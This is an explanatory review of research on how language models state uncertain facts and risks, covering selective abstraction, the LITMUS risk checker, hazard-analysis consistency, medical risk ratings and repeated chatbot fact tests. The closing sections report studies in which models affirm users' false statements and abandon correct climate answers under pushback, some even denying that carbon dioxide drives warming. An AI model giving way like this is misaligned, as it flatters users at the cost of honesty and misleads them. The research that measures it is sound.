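Deleting a claim can also remove information the model is confident about. If a model is unsure whether Alan Turing was born in London but confident that he was born in England, it can give the country instead of dropping the claim. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, call this selective abstraction. The model splits its answer into claims and states its confidence in each. For every claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions and rates those too. The program keeps the most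 specific version above the threshold and deletes the claim if there is none. The model then combines the remaining claims into a new text.

To compare this with deletion, the researchers needed to measure how much information a claim contains. They used the number of things it could describe:

I = 1 − ln(number that fit the claim) / ln(number of that type).

The database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore contains 1 − 9.92/16.33 = 0.39 units of information, and "born in England" contains 0.28. Replacing the first claim with the second keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting it keeps none.

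Goren and colleagues varied the threshold and plotted the share of unsupported claims against the share of information kept. The table shows the area under this curve, multiplied by 100. Lower values are better.

| Model | Biographies: deletion / abstraction | LongFact (questions on many subjects): deletion / abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 / 7.5 | 14.0 / 12.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 / 44.6 | 36.4 / 29.0 |
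| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 / 59.0 | 32.4 / 27.9 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 47.0 / 40.3 | 15.8 / 14.0 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 45.9 / 41.1 | 30.3 / 27.3 |

Abstraction did better in every case, by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact. Part of this gain probably comes from rewriting claims instead of deleting them. The full method was only 7% to 8% better than letting the model revise each uncertain claim freely, without an ordered series of vaguer versions.

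They also chose thresholds from labelled examples to meet a target error rate, and the average results were close to the target. But the target applies to the share of unsupported claims, which is a weaker guarantee than in conformal filtering, where a single unsupported claim makes the whole answer a failure.

Selective abstraction relies on the model's own confidence, so it leaves wrong claims unchanged when the model is confident in them. A vaguer claim can also be true but useless. For example, replacing an uncertain dose with "a moderate dose" makes the sentence safer to assert but doesn't help the patient. In the researchers' tests on factual questions, human and model judges generally preferred the revised answers to the originals, though how strongly varied between models.

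### Training a model to meet a target

Models may not follow an instruction about how reliable their answers should be, though giving one would be simpler than checking and deleting claims. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) found that how often open models declined to answer depended on the format of the instruction and did not rise with the confidence threshold it stated. Adding a line that named the reply for declining and restricted the format raised the share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share by 0.8 percentage points with that line, when it had little room to rise, and by 5.5 points without it.

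In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write answers in which a requested share of the claims are correct, which they call factuality-controlled generation. They had Mistral 7B write biographies, then asked it whether each claim was true or false and used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence in the claim. They deleted the claims with the lowest confidence until the share of correct ones reached a chosen level, and GPT-4 merged the rest into a readable text. Repeating this for levels from 10% to 100% gave 3,302 training examples, each with a question, a level and an answer. After training, the model writes the shorter answer directly, without a filter.

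The table shows how often biographies of 183 other people reached the requested share of correct claims.

| Method | 80% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Instruction only | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Instruction after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Training helped most at the strictest level, but even there more than three-quarters of the biographies contained an error. The model also didn't learn the scale properly. A biography without errors meets the 80% and 90% levels too, so a user who wants 80% has a better chance of getting it by requesting 100% (at least 23.6%, instead of 18.7%), though the biography would probably be shorter.

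The instruction may have caused some of the failures. Gong and colleagues asked the model for information it was, for example, "90% confident" in. That confidence level applies to each claim, but they measured the share of correct claims in the whole answer. They tested only this one small model, released in 2023, so a larger current model might follow the instruction better.

They also report that, for a given level of accuracy, the trained model generally gave more information than the untrained one. But their measure of information counts every claim in the answer, correct or not.

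## Checking and filtering statements about risk

Somebody has to label example claims as supported or unsupported before choosing a threshold for deleting factual claims. For a claim about risk, the right label may be unclear even to an expert. Suppose a model reviews the plan for a voice-control system in cars and writes that the system could treat some drivers unfairly because it will misunderstand their accents. A complaint would show that the harm was possible, but the claim could still be true if nobody complained for a year.

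Tirupathi and colleagues point out that two equally well-informed experts can still disagree about whether a risk applies, since the answer depends partly on which harms they think matter. One might call it unfair treatment when a driver has to repeat a command, while another might object only if the delay is dangerous. Error rates for different accents would inform this disagreement but wouldn't settle it. For a new hazard, there may be no error rates, incident reports or studies to consult, although a risk that nobody has recorded may be the most useful one to point out.

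### Three kinds of risk claim

| Kind of claim | Example | What a checker can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| That a risk applies | "This drug can damage the liver" | Case reports, past incidents, known mechanisms |
| How likely it is | "About 3 patients in 1,000 will have liver damage" | Outcomes in many similar patients, or a tested formula |
| What warning to give | "Have your liver tested every month" | Guidelines, and the costs of a needless or missing warning |

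When a model states that a risk applies, estimates its likelihood and chooses a warning, it can get one of these right and another wrong. It might correctly state that a drug can damage the liver but put the chance at 30% when it is 0.3%. Likelihood is the easiest to check, because researchers can compare the stated chances with outcomes over many patients and test whether the chances follow the rules of probability. A claim that a risk applies is vaguer. Almost anything could happen, so somebody has to decide how small a chance is worth mentioning. The choice of warning also depends on how people weigh a needless blood test against an undetected liver injury.

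A yes-or-no question can hide a model's uncertainty about a risk. For *Leveraging Large Language Models (LLMs) as Domain Experts in a Validation Process* (2024), Badenes-Olmedo, García-Cuesta and colleagues asked four models ten questions, such as whether hypertension increases the risk of death from COVID-19. They asked each question ten times at the lowest available temperature, and the yes-or-no answers never changed. When they also allowed the answer "controversy", GPT-4 and Mistral Large changed their answers to four of the ten questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro to seven and Llama 2 70B to eight. No model answered "no" to any question when "controversy" was available. Three of the changes were appropriate, because the questions concerned disputed treatments. But Gemini also switched from "yes" to "controversy" on hypertension, which the researchers considered settled.

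### How LITMUS checks whether a risk applies

Tirupathi and colleagues at IBM Research built LITMUS to check whether published evidence supports a claimed risk. LITMUS takes a description of an AI system and one of 24 risk categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, such as privacy leaks or environmental harm, and combines them into a sentence stating that the risk applies to the system. Llama 3.3 70B splits this sentence into smaller claims about parts of the system. LITMUS then searches Google for passages and uses FactReasoner to estimate the probability that each smaller claim is true. It accepts the original claim if the passages support more than half of the smaller ones.

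For a speech-command system in cars, LITMUS split the risk of unfair discrimination into two claims, found 14 passages and gave the claims an average probability of 0.999999. One passage was about bias in speech recognition, but several others were about self-driving cars or AI in general. The probability was therefore so high more because there were many passages than because they were relevant. In another example, LITMUS gave a probability of 0.98 to the risk of toxic content in a system that analyses data from vehicle fleets. According to its source, training data from public websites is likely to contain toxic material, but this concern applies to a great many AI systems.

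The researchers tested LITMUS on 320 cases. They took 200 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and had a language model rewrite each incident as a neutral description of the system before anything went wrong. No database records which risks do not apply to a system, so they had ChatGPT write the other 120 cases, five for each risk category. They ran every case in two wordings, one stating that the risk applies and the other that it does not. They compared LITMUS with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B.

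| Wording | System | Real risks found | Missed risks | False alarms | Correct rejections | Cases judged risky | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is a risk" | GPT-OSS | 199 | 1 | 32 | 88 | 231 | 0.92 |
| "Is a risk" | LITMUS | 196 | 4 | 33 | 87 | 229 | 0.91 |
| "Is not a risk" | GPT-OSS | 200 | 0 | 55 | 65 | 255 | 0.87 |
| "Is not a risk" | LITMUS | 177 | 23 | 11 | 109 | 188 | 0.91 |

These F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that called every case risky would score 0.77.

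Tirupathi and colleagues' counts show that LITMUS is sensitive to the wording, although they conclude that it is not. With the negative wording, the number of cases LITMUS judged risky fell from 229 to 188, so at least 41 of its 320 verdicts changed. The number for GPT-OSS rose from 231 to 255, so at least 24 of its verdicts changed. LITMUS's F1 stayed at 0.91 only because it missed 19 more risks but raised 22 fewer false alarms.

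The paper also gives LITMUS an accuracy of 94% with the negative wording, but that figure is its precision. The counts show 286 correct verdicts out of 320, an accuracy of 89%. GPT-OSS with the positive wording was the most accurate of the four combinations, with 287 correct verdicts.

It is also unclear why the negative wording made LITMUS find fewer risks. LITMUS treats a claim as unsupported when the evidence is undecided, so it rejects "this is a risk" in such cases. By the same rule it should reject "this is not a risk" and let the risk stand, so the negative wording should lead it to find more risks. Perhaps searching for "not a risk" brings up more reassuring pages.

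### Invented safe cases and a real failure

The 120 cases without a risk are probably easier than real ones. In one, a spell-checker corrects an offline document using a fixed dictionary, and the model should reject environmental harm as a risk. Many of these descriptions name the safeguards that rule out the risk, whereas the descriptions based on incidents tend to state what a system aims to do. The style alone could therefore give a model some indication of the right answer.

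ChatGPT's labels can also be wrong. For example, it described a system that decides who can get credit using only records of income and spending, and labelled the system free of unfair discrimination. But income and spending can differ between groups because of past discrimination, so a system that never sees a person's race or sex may still treat some groups worse. A reviewer who raised this risk would have a good argument, but the test would count it as a false alarm.

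LITMUS also rejected a risk that had already caused a failure. The property company Zillow closed its home-buying division after its price predictions proved inaccurate, and the incident database lists this as a lack of capability or robustness. Using the neutral description of a price-forecasting model, LITMUS retrieved a source reporting that machine learning predicts house prices with high accuracy, and concluded that the evidence contradicted the risk. A model that is accurate on average can still fail when the market changes, so the source may well be right about typical accuracy without ruling out the risk. The neutral description also left out that a company was using the forecasts to buy houses.

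Another weakness is that LITMUS accepts a risk only if more than half of its smaller claims are supported. This threshold makes sense for rating the overall accuracy of a biography, but a system is risky if even one part of it can cause harm. For a program that grades exams, LITMUS found evidence for one claim about poor robustness and evidence against another. The risk would score exactly 0.5, so LITMUS would reject it despite the supporting evidence.

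Three experts reviewed 50 of LITMUS's records. A majority found that the smaller claim fitted the system's description in 98% of cases, that the evidence was relevant in 81%, and that LITMUS had correctly judged whether it supported the claim in 86%. However, two experts agreed on average only 67% of the time about relevance and 62% about support. The experts didn't judge whether each risk was serious enough to report, which is where their opinion would matter most.

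LITMUS is more useful for finding sources. When Tirupathi and colleagues checked 75 references from GPT-OSS, only a third had the title of a real publication, and under a fifth had the correct author, year, venue and link. LITMUS links to pages it has retrieved, so a reviewer can read the evidence and reject it if it doesn't address the claim, as with the house prices.

### When fewer false alarms justify more missed risks

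With the negative wording, using LITMUS instead of GPT-OSS avoids 44 false alarms (55 − 11) but misses 23 more real risks. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed risk cost m. LITMUS then saves 44 and loses 23m, so it is worth using only if

m < 44/23 ≈ 1.9.

In other words, a missed risk would have to be less than about twice as bad as a false alarm. Few safety engineers would accept that if a false alarm takes an hour to check and a missed risk could injure someone. With the positive wording, LITMUS had one more false alarm and three more missed risks than GPT-OSS, so there is no trade-off to consider.

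The break-even point also depends on how many of the candidate risks are real. In the test, 62.5% were, but someone who works through a list of 24 categories for every new system will probably find that most do not apply. If a share p of the candidates is real and the error rates stay the same, the break-even cost is

m = [(1 − p) × 44/120] / [p × 23/200].

If 100 of 1,000 candidates were real risks, LITMUS would avoid 330 false alarms but miss 11.5 more real risks. Using it would be worthwhile if missing a real risk were less than about 29 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one candidate in 100 were real, that threshold would rise to about 316. The filter can therefore be reasonable for a long list of remote possibilities but a poor choice for a short list of likely hazards. The error rates may differ in practice, though, because real safe systems are probably harder to recognise than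 the ones ChatGPT invented.

Drug-interaction warnings give an idea of how many candidates are real in practice. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients and asked it to report only major or contraindicated interactions. They compared its 726 alerts with UpToDate, a reference program doctors use to check for interactions.

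| UpToDate's rating | Alerts from ChatGPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Avoid the combination | 21 |
| Consider changing the treatment | 59 |
| Monitor the patient | 262 |
| No action needed | 35 |
| No known interaction | 349 |

UpToDate classed only 80 of the alerts (11%) as serious. With that share of real risks, LITMUS's error rates would put the break-even at about 26. Some of the other alerts may be justified, since UpToDate can also miss interactions. ChatGPT-5 also missed 25 interactions for which UpToDate advised considering a change of treatment, which no filter could have restored.

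ChatGPT-5 put 63 patients in the "major" category, and UpToDate agreed on 44 of them (69.8%). The paper presents this as its main sensitivity figure, but it doesn't show how often ChatGPT-5 detected an interaction. The paper also reports a median of zero UpToDate interactions per patient, which conflicts with its report that 84 of the 101 patients had at least one serious interaction.

Other models also miss dangerous combinations. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* found that models missed interactions in the "avoid combination" category in 24% to 30% of cases with four to six drugs. The missed interactions included enoxaparin with alteplase, which raises the risk of bleeding. High overall accuracy can hide such failures when most cases are safe. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found this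 in models that predict whether an AI agent's actions will be unsafe.

The calculation above treats every false alarm as equally harmful, but people who receive too many may start to ignore real alarms. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) cites research in which clinicians overrode more than 90% of drug-interaction alerts. People can miss a risk by ignoring the alert about it, so avoiding false alarms can also prevent missed risks.

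### Repeating a hazard analysis

LITMUS starts from a fixed list of risks, but safety engineers often have to write the list themselves. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently language models write such lists using a method called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis. The analyst lists everything that controls a system and every action each controller can take, then asks of each action whether it could be dangerous to leave it out, to take it, to take it at the wrong time, or to continue it for too long or too short a time. For an emergency brake, the answers would include braking too late and releasing the brake too soon.

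In one tool, a program creates an entry for each question about each action, and the model either describes the danger or explains why there is none. With four questions per action, three controllers with four actions each would give 48 entries. This stops the model from skipping a question, but the model still chooses the controllers and actions, so the length of the analysis can vary.

The number of unsafe actions listed varied mostly between models. Four models analysed a description of the tool itself, using the same instructions at temperature zero. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each listed 48 unsafe actions, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed 128 and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 248. In two further runs with different random seeds, Gemini listed 128 again each time, while Claude's three runs averaged 253 with a standard deviation of 17. Gemini's repeatability is little evidence of completeness, since Claude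 listed almost twice as many unsafe actions. Claude's longer list is not necessarily better, because some entries may be trivial or overlap, and safety engineers did not score the analyses.

A model can list a similar number of unsafe actions in each run while the safety topics it covers change. Tetteh and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini analyse the tool three times under several sets of instructions. With no added principles, the two models listed 143 unsafe actions on average, and the count varied by 18% between runs. With the full set of safety principles, they listed 97, and the count varied by only 2.4%. But agreement between runs on which safety topics came up fell from 0.75 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

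The researchers also failed to reproduce one of their own earlier findings. An exploratory run had suggested that the analysis covered all eight principles for governing such tools only with the full set of added instructions. In a new run with fixed settings, it covered six principles with no added instructions and three with the full set. The averages over three seeds were 4.7 and 3.0, respectively. The researchers attribute the original result to random variation.

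The measured disagreement also depends on how the researchers match the entries. An early version of the tool compared identifiers and reported 100% disagreement when two models had only used different names for the same controllers. The current version counts shared words, but a comparison by meaning found 43 to 61 percentage points more matches.

Two analyses can also agree on a hazard but disagree on how serious it is. *SAFARI* (2026), a test of hazard analysis for cars, found that models often identify the main malfunction but leave out circumstances such as a curved road, a slippery surface or poor visibility. They also misjudge whether the driver could still avoid an accident. The car industry's standard sets the required safety level from ratings of severity, exposure and controllability, so one wrong rating can weaken the safety requirements even when the analysis names the right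 hazard. For example, in a frequent situation that could kill someone, changing controllability from "difficult" to "normally controllable" lowers the required level from D, the strictest, to C.

### Repeating a risk rating

A model can also give different risk ratings for the same case. In the 2024 study *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, ChatGPT-4 gave different scores to identical patient data over five trials. Its average score was close to that of TIMI, an established measure of heart risk, but its individual scores differed from TIMI's in nearly half of cases.

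A newer model had similar problems. In *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, Heston and Hwang (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 rate the chance of a blood clot in the lung as low, intermediate or high. They compared its ratings with the revised Geneva score, which adds points for each finding. For example, a patient over 65 (1 point) with a previous clot (3), recent surgery (2) and a heart rate of 104 (5) scores 11, the minimum for high risk. The score allows only 384 combinations of findings, so they tested each one twice in each of two wordings.

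| Result | Every finding listed as present or absent | Only present findings listed |
|---|---|---|
| Same rating in both runs | 73.4% | 77.1% |
| Rating matched the Geneva score | 41.7% | 62.6% |
| High-risk profiles rated low | 24.2% | 1.4% |
| Pairs in which more risk factors led to a lower rating | 2.5–3.0% | 2.3–3.3% |

When Heston and Hwang listed the findings without naming the Geneva score and asked for a weight for each, the model gave the exact published points in all 20 trials. It was less reliable at applying those points to a patient. Among profiles with the same Geneva score, those that listed more absent findings more often got the lower rating, so the model may have treated absent findings as evidence of lower risk.

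The last row of the table reports an internal consistency check. Adding a risk factor should never lower the rating, whatever points a doctor assigns to it. The model broke this rule in only about 3% of comparisons, although its ratings differed from the Geneva score for 37% to 58% of profiles. A model that rates nearly everyone too low can easily pass this check. Some of the violations may be ordinary variation between runs. The study has no patient outcomes, so it can't show whether the model or the score was more accurate when they disagreed.

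Some inconsistent ratings are easy to repair. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (2026) asked models for a ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke as a percentage, and for a risk category under European guidelines. The limits for each category depend on age, so a 3% risk is high at 45 but low to moderate at 60. The category matched the model's own percentage in 37.5% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 85.7% for GPT-5.

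The researchers then used a rule to assign the category from the model's percentage. Agreement with the reference categories, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, rose from 0.60 to 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.57 to 0.87 for GPT-5. Most of these mistakes therefore came from misapplying the limits, which an ordinary program can apply without error. Using a rule would not help if the percentage itself were wrong.

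### Risky language and factual error

An answer can be factually correct and still lead a patient to do something dangerous. Doshi tested whether potentially harmful language tends to occur in answers with factual errors. Six small models, three of them adapted for medicine, answered 200 real questions from patients. Three judging models then gave each answer six ratings, from 0 to 5, for how much harm could follow if the patient acted on it. The ratings covered treatment instructions, drug combinations to avoid, doses, advice on urgency, mentions of high-risk medicines, and overconfident statements. For example, advice to try a saline rinse scores 1, while "stop your insulin" scores 5. The highest of the six ratings is the answer's overall score.

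For 50 of the questions, doctors had listed facts that a good answer must contain. Across the 300 answers to these questions, the correlation between the risk score and the factual error rate was −0.065 (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.05). Doshi concludes that risky language and factual error are independent, so testing for one doesn't replace testing for the other.

This result is weak evidence for the conclusion, though the conclusion is plausible. The error rate is the share of required facts that an entailment model did not find in the answer, so an answer that omits a fact is marked partly wrong, but one that includes every required fact and adds a dangerous falsehood is marked fully correct. The study mainly shows that risky language is only weakly related to an answer's completeness. The judges also disagreed often. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their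 agreement was 0.71 for doses but only 0.31 for overconfident statements and 0.19 for high-risk medicines. Noisy scores push a correlation towards zero even when two things are related.

A filter that deleted sentences with high risk scores would remove some of the warnings that patients need most. A warning not to take warfarin with another drug scores 4 on this scale whether or not it is correct, because the scale is designed not to measure accuracy.

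Medical training changed the kind of risky language more than the amount. Average scores for the six models ranged only from 1.24 to 1.43. Two of the three medical models mentioned high-risk medicines less often than their paired general models, but scored higher for overconfidence.

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) reports that the share of answers to medical questions that included a general disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. A repetition check would not detect a warning that is missing from every answer. The decline's effect on patients is uncertain because the study did not count specific warnings, which are more useful than a reminder that the model is not a doctor.

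### When a search finds no evidence

If a search finds no evidence of harm, the harm may be absent, rare, recent or recorded somewhere else. *Confident but unsupported* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied how five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, handle missing evidence when rating the risk that a drug will injure the liver. The models rated 47 drugs from memory, then again using only titles and abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. For 38 of the drugs, the supplied records contained no direct evidence about liver injury.

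When the models answered from memory, they declined to rate these 38 drugs only 5% to 33% of the time. When given the PubMed records, they always declined, but only because the prompt required it whenever there was no direct evidence. The result shows that models can follow such a rule, but it doesn't show that they can identify missing evidence without being told to.

The rule prevented many unsupported low-risk ratings. When answering from memory, each model had between 6 and 12 cases in which it confidently rated a drug as low-risk although reference databases link it to liver injury. With the rule, four models had no such cases and the fifth had one. Repeating the question would have exposed few of these problems, because for the 38 drugs without direct evidence, all three of a model's answers from memory matched about 90% to 95% of the time.

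The rule also reduced false alarms. For ten drugs chosen as examples of low liver risk, two models gave seven high-risk ratings from memory, but no model gave any under the rule. When there was direct evidence, all five models answered, but Qwen3.6-35B chose a definite category in only 26% of these answers and called the risk uncertain in the rest. The other models chose a definite category at least 89% of the time.

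The weak point was the original search, which found direct evidence for only nine of the 14 drugs that had it. Shi and colleagues found the other five when they searched PubMed again. A label with the wording "This search found no direct evidence" would have been correct for all 38 drugs, while one stating that no evidence exists would have been wrong for those five.

### Deleting, labelling or asking an expert

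LITMUS's verdict doesn't distinguish undecided claims from contradicted ones. A user who sees only the verdict can't tell whether the evidence points to safety or there is no evidence. Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge this and advise treating undecided claims as gaps in the evidence, which deleting the claims would hide.

If there are again 1,000 candidate risks, of which 100 are real, LITMUS would reject about 829 of them at its error rates with the negative wording, including about 12 real risks. Deleting all the rejected candidates would shorten the list greatly, but nobody would know that the 12 real risks had been on it. Moving the rejected candidates to a second list, labelled with what the search found, would keep the 12 visible but leave readers with hundreds of items they might never look at. An expert who checked the whole second list would read about 72 items for every real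 risk recovered.

A consistency check can shorten the expert's list. LITMUS could delete risks it rejects in both wordings, report those it accepts in both, and send the rest to an expert. On the 320 test cases, the expert would get between 41 and 71 items, depending on how many errors the two wordings share, which the published totals don't show. If the expert judged all of them correctly, the process would miss at most four real risks, compared with 23 for the negative wording alone, and leave at most 11 false alarms. It would still miss any real risk that LITMUS rejects in both wordings, so severe hazards may need an expert even when the verdicts agree.

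For drug safety, *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* recommends sending every alert to a clinician and never letting a model change a prescription automatically. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* notes that models do well on common drug interactions but fail on rare ones and on guidelines newer than their training data. A search is also likely to find little in these cases, so they are a good use of an expert's limited time.

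Experts do not always agree either. Two reviewers in the liver study read six answers that either rated a drug as high-risk or seemed to warn too strongly. One reviewer thought only one answer went too far, while the other thought all six did. Of 24 low-risk ratings, one reviewer found none inappropriately reassuring and the other found three. But both agreed that the models were right to decline in all 15 refusals they reviewed.

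## Tests of public chatbots over time and under disagreement

Most experiments on consistency question a fixed version of a model over a short period, often without web search. A public chatbot, by contrast, may search the web before it answers, its developer can replace the underlying model without notice, and users can argue with it. The correct answer can also change between tests. Tests that include these conditions are closer to what people experience, but they make it harder to tell why an answer changed.

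### The same questions every day

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers ten weeks in which the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day. Its staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. These ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. There were five criteria:

- Factuality: the claims are accurate and reflect the evidence.
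- Transparency: the chatbot names good sources and admits uncertainty.
- Timeliness: the information is current, or the chatbot recognises that it may not be.
- Consistency: the chatbot gives "materially the same answer" over time and when the wording changes.
- Civic responsibility: answers on democratic questions are balanced and do not amplify misinformation.

Asking the same question every day can catch occasional errors that a single test would probably miss. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on a random 5% of days, asking once has a 5% chance of revealing the error, while asking on 70 days has a 97% chance (1 − 0.95⁷⁰).

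Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several applied one rule to the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. For example, many patients in England pay for prescriptions, which are free for everyone in Wales. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

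Tests of consistency over time need dated reference answers because the correct answer can change. Suppose a benefit rate rises halfway through the 70 days. A chatbot that gives the old rate throughout is perfectly consistent but wrong for 35 days. A chatbot that switches to the new rate on the right day is always correct, yet its answers match on only 49% of pairs of days.

### Asking again after a fact check

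In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact tested whether chatbots correct themselves when new evidence appears. Just before publishing a fact check, its reporters put a neutral question about the claim to ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Google's Gemini. They asked again after publication. These are four of the cases:

| Subject | Before the fact check | After the fact check |
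|---|---|---|
| Fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window | ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro called it real | All three corrected themselves |
| Fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission | ChatGPT, Grok and two Gemini models called it real | Grok corrected itself, but both Gemini models repeated the error |
| Real footage of a market fire in 2020 | Gemini 3.1 Pro called it AI-generated | Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the error |
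| New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and Britain | Grok attributed a false statement to him | Grok dropped the statement but denied that he was mayor |

Some of the corrected answers cited Full Fact's article, so this new evidence probably caused the change. These corrections are justified, although a simple repetition check would count them as inconsistencies. In Grok's answer about Mamdani, one claim improved while another got worse.

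Full Fact counted 39 major errors in five months but does not give the total number of questions, so nobody can calculate an error rate. The list has 33 entries from before publication and six from after it, and one entry can cover several models. Of the six later entries, five are old errors that persisted and one is Grok's new error about Mamdani.

OpenAI objected to the method, pointing out that Full Fact had used a developer interface, which differs from the ordinary ChatGPT product, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. That retest is weak evidence about the original errors because Google ran it after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact checks were already online and available to the website.

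### Why did the answer change?

If a chatbot answers a question wrongly on Sunday and correctly on Monday, the developer may have updated the model, a web page may have changed, the search may have found a different page, or the model may have sampled different tokens. Full Fact's before-and-after trial used ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 without specifying exact versions, so model updates could also explain any differences between its two rounds.

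A longer series of answers helps to rule out random variation. Suppose five of ten daily answers are wrong. If the errors fell on random days, the chance that all five would come before the first correct answer would be 1 in 252. A single switch from wrong to correct answers therefore suggests that something changed in the chatbot or its sources, while answers that go back and forth are more likely to be random.

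The pattern alone doesn't show whether the model was updated or a source changed. To find out, a tester could ask the same questions several times a day, save the pages the chatbot cites, and also put the questions to a fixed version of the model with search switched off. If the public chatbot's answer changed on the day a cited page changed, and the fixed version's answer stayed the same, the page would be the most likely cause. But developers usually offer fixed versions only through the kind of interface that OpenAI and Google consider unrepresentative.

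### Variation between questions

The high variance reported for CitizenQuery-UK, a larger test of British public information, is between questions, not over time. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) collected 2,781 pages from the government's website, gov.uk. The model Qwen 2.5 72B used these pages to write 22,066 questions and expected answers for invented people of different ages, incomes and regions. The researchers tested 11 models through developer interfaces at temperature zero. Seven answered 7,355 questions, and the four commercial OpenAI models answered a sample of 500.

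The small model Llama 3.1 8B split each answer into claims and judged whether the expected answer supported them. The score was F1@K, with K set to the number of facts in the expected answer. The table shows results for five of the models when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation | Claims beyond the expected number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
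| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.183 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.923 | 0.217 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 0.226 | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.329 | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 0.269 | 5.7 |

The means are lower than the medians because a minority of answers scored very badly. If a model scored zero on 15% of questions (about one in seven) and 0.95 on the rest, its mean would be 0.81 and its standard deviation 0.34, close to the figures for ChatGPT 5.2. A user can't easily tell which answers are almost worthless, since the models declined to answer fewer than 1.4% of questions.

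The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit that led the work, concludes that AI models are "inconsistent and hard to rely upon". The variance supports "hard to rely upon", but it does not show that the models are inconsistent in the sense of changing their answers, because each model answered each question only once per type of prompt. A model that gave exactly the same answers every day, including the same bad ones, would have the same standard deviation.

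These errors can harm users. In examples from the Open Data Institute, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, and Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland, which it is not. Full Fact found similar failures on rules that differ between the four UK nations.

The published scores are probably too high. Even with perfect recall, a mean score of 0.873 requires a precision of roughly 0.77 or more. If an expected answer contained ten facts, Claude 4.5 Haiku would make about 27 claims, and the ten facts would have to support about 21 of them. Several claims can rest on one fact, but the researchers found that extracted claims rarely overlapped. The judge more likely accepted many claims missing from the expected answer, though some of these may still be true.

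Because government information changes constantly, Majithia and colleagues are developing a program to keep the expected answers up to date.

### When the user disagrees

People also ask chatbots to reconsider, sometimes because the people themselves believe something false. The University of Arizona's *Study*, a summary of research in the journal *Scientific Reports*, describes tests of seven models, all now old, in long conversations. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini; Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet; Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro; Meta's Llama 3 70B; and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

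When a conversation contained repeated false statements, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least likely. All seven models did worse on obscure topics. Some models went back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, which the researchers call reverberation. A test that recorded only the last reply would miss this, and its result would depend on when the conversation stopped.

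DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable when the prompts became more argumentative, mostly because it tended to reply sarcastically and the researchers could not interpret sarcasm reliably. Its ranking may therefore reflect the difficulty of scoring its replies more than a tendency to change its position.

Newer models also abandon correct answers when challenged. On 16 November 2026, UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London presented a report on up to 33 models at the COP31 climate conference. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 of the models. They first simply disagreed, then claimed to be experts, and finally invented evidence. Every model abandoned some correct answers, and some even denied that carbon dioxide is the main cause of climate change.

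Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. This fall indicates how often models gave way, which a count of those models does not. If the researchers measured it only on answers that were originally correct, 31% to 35% of those answers changed. If they measured it on all answers, the share depends on the starting accuracy. The best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions correctly, and a fall from that level would mean that 32% to 40% of correct answers changed.

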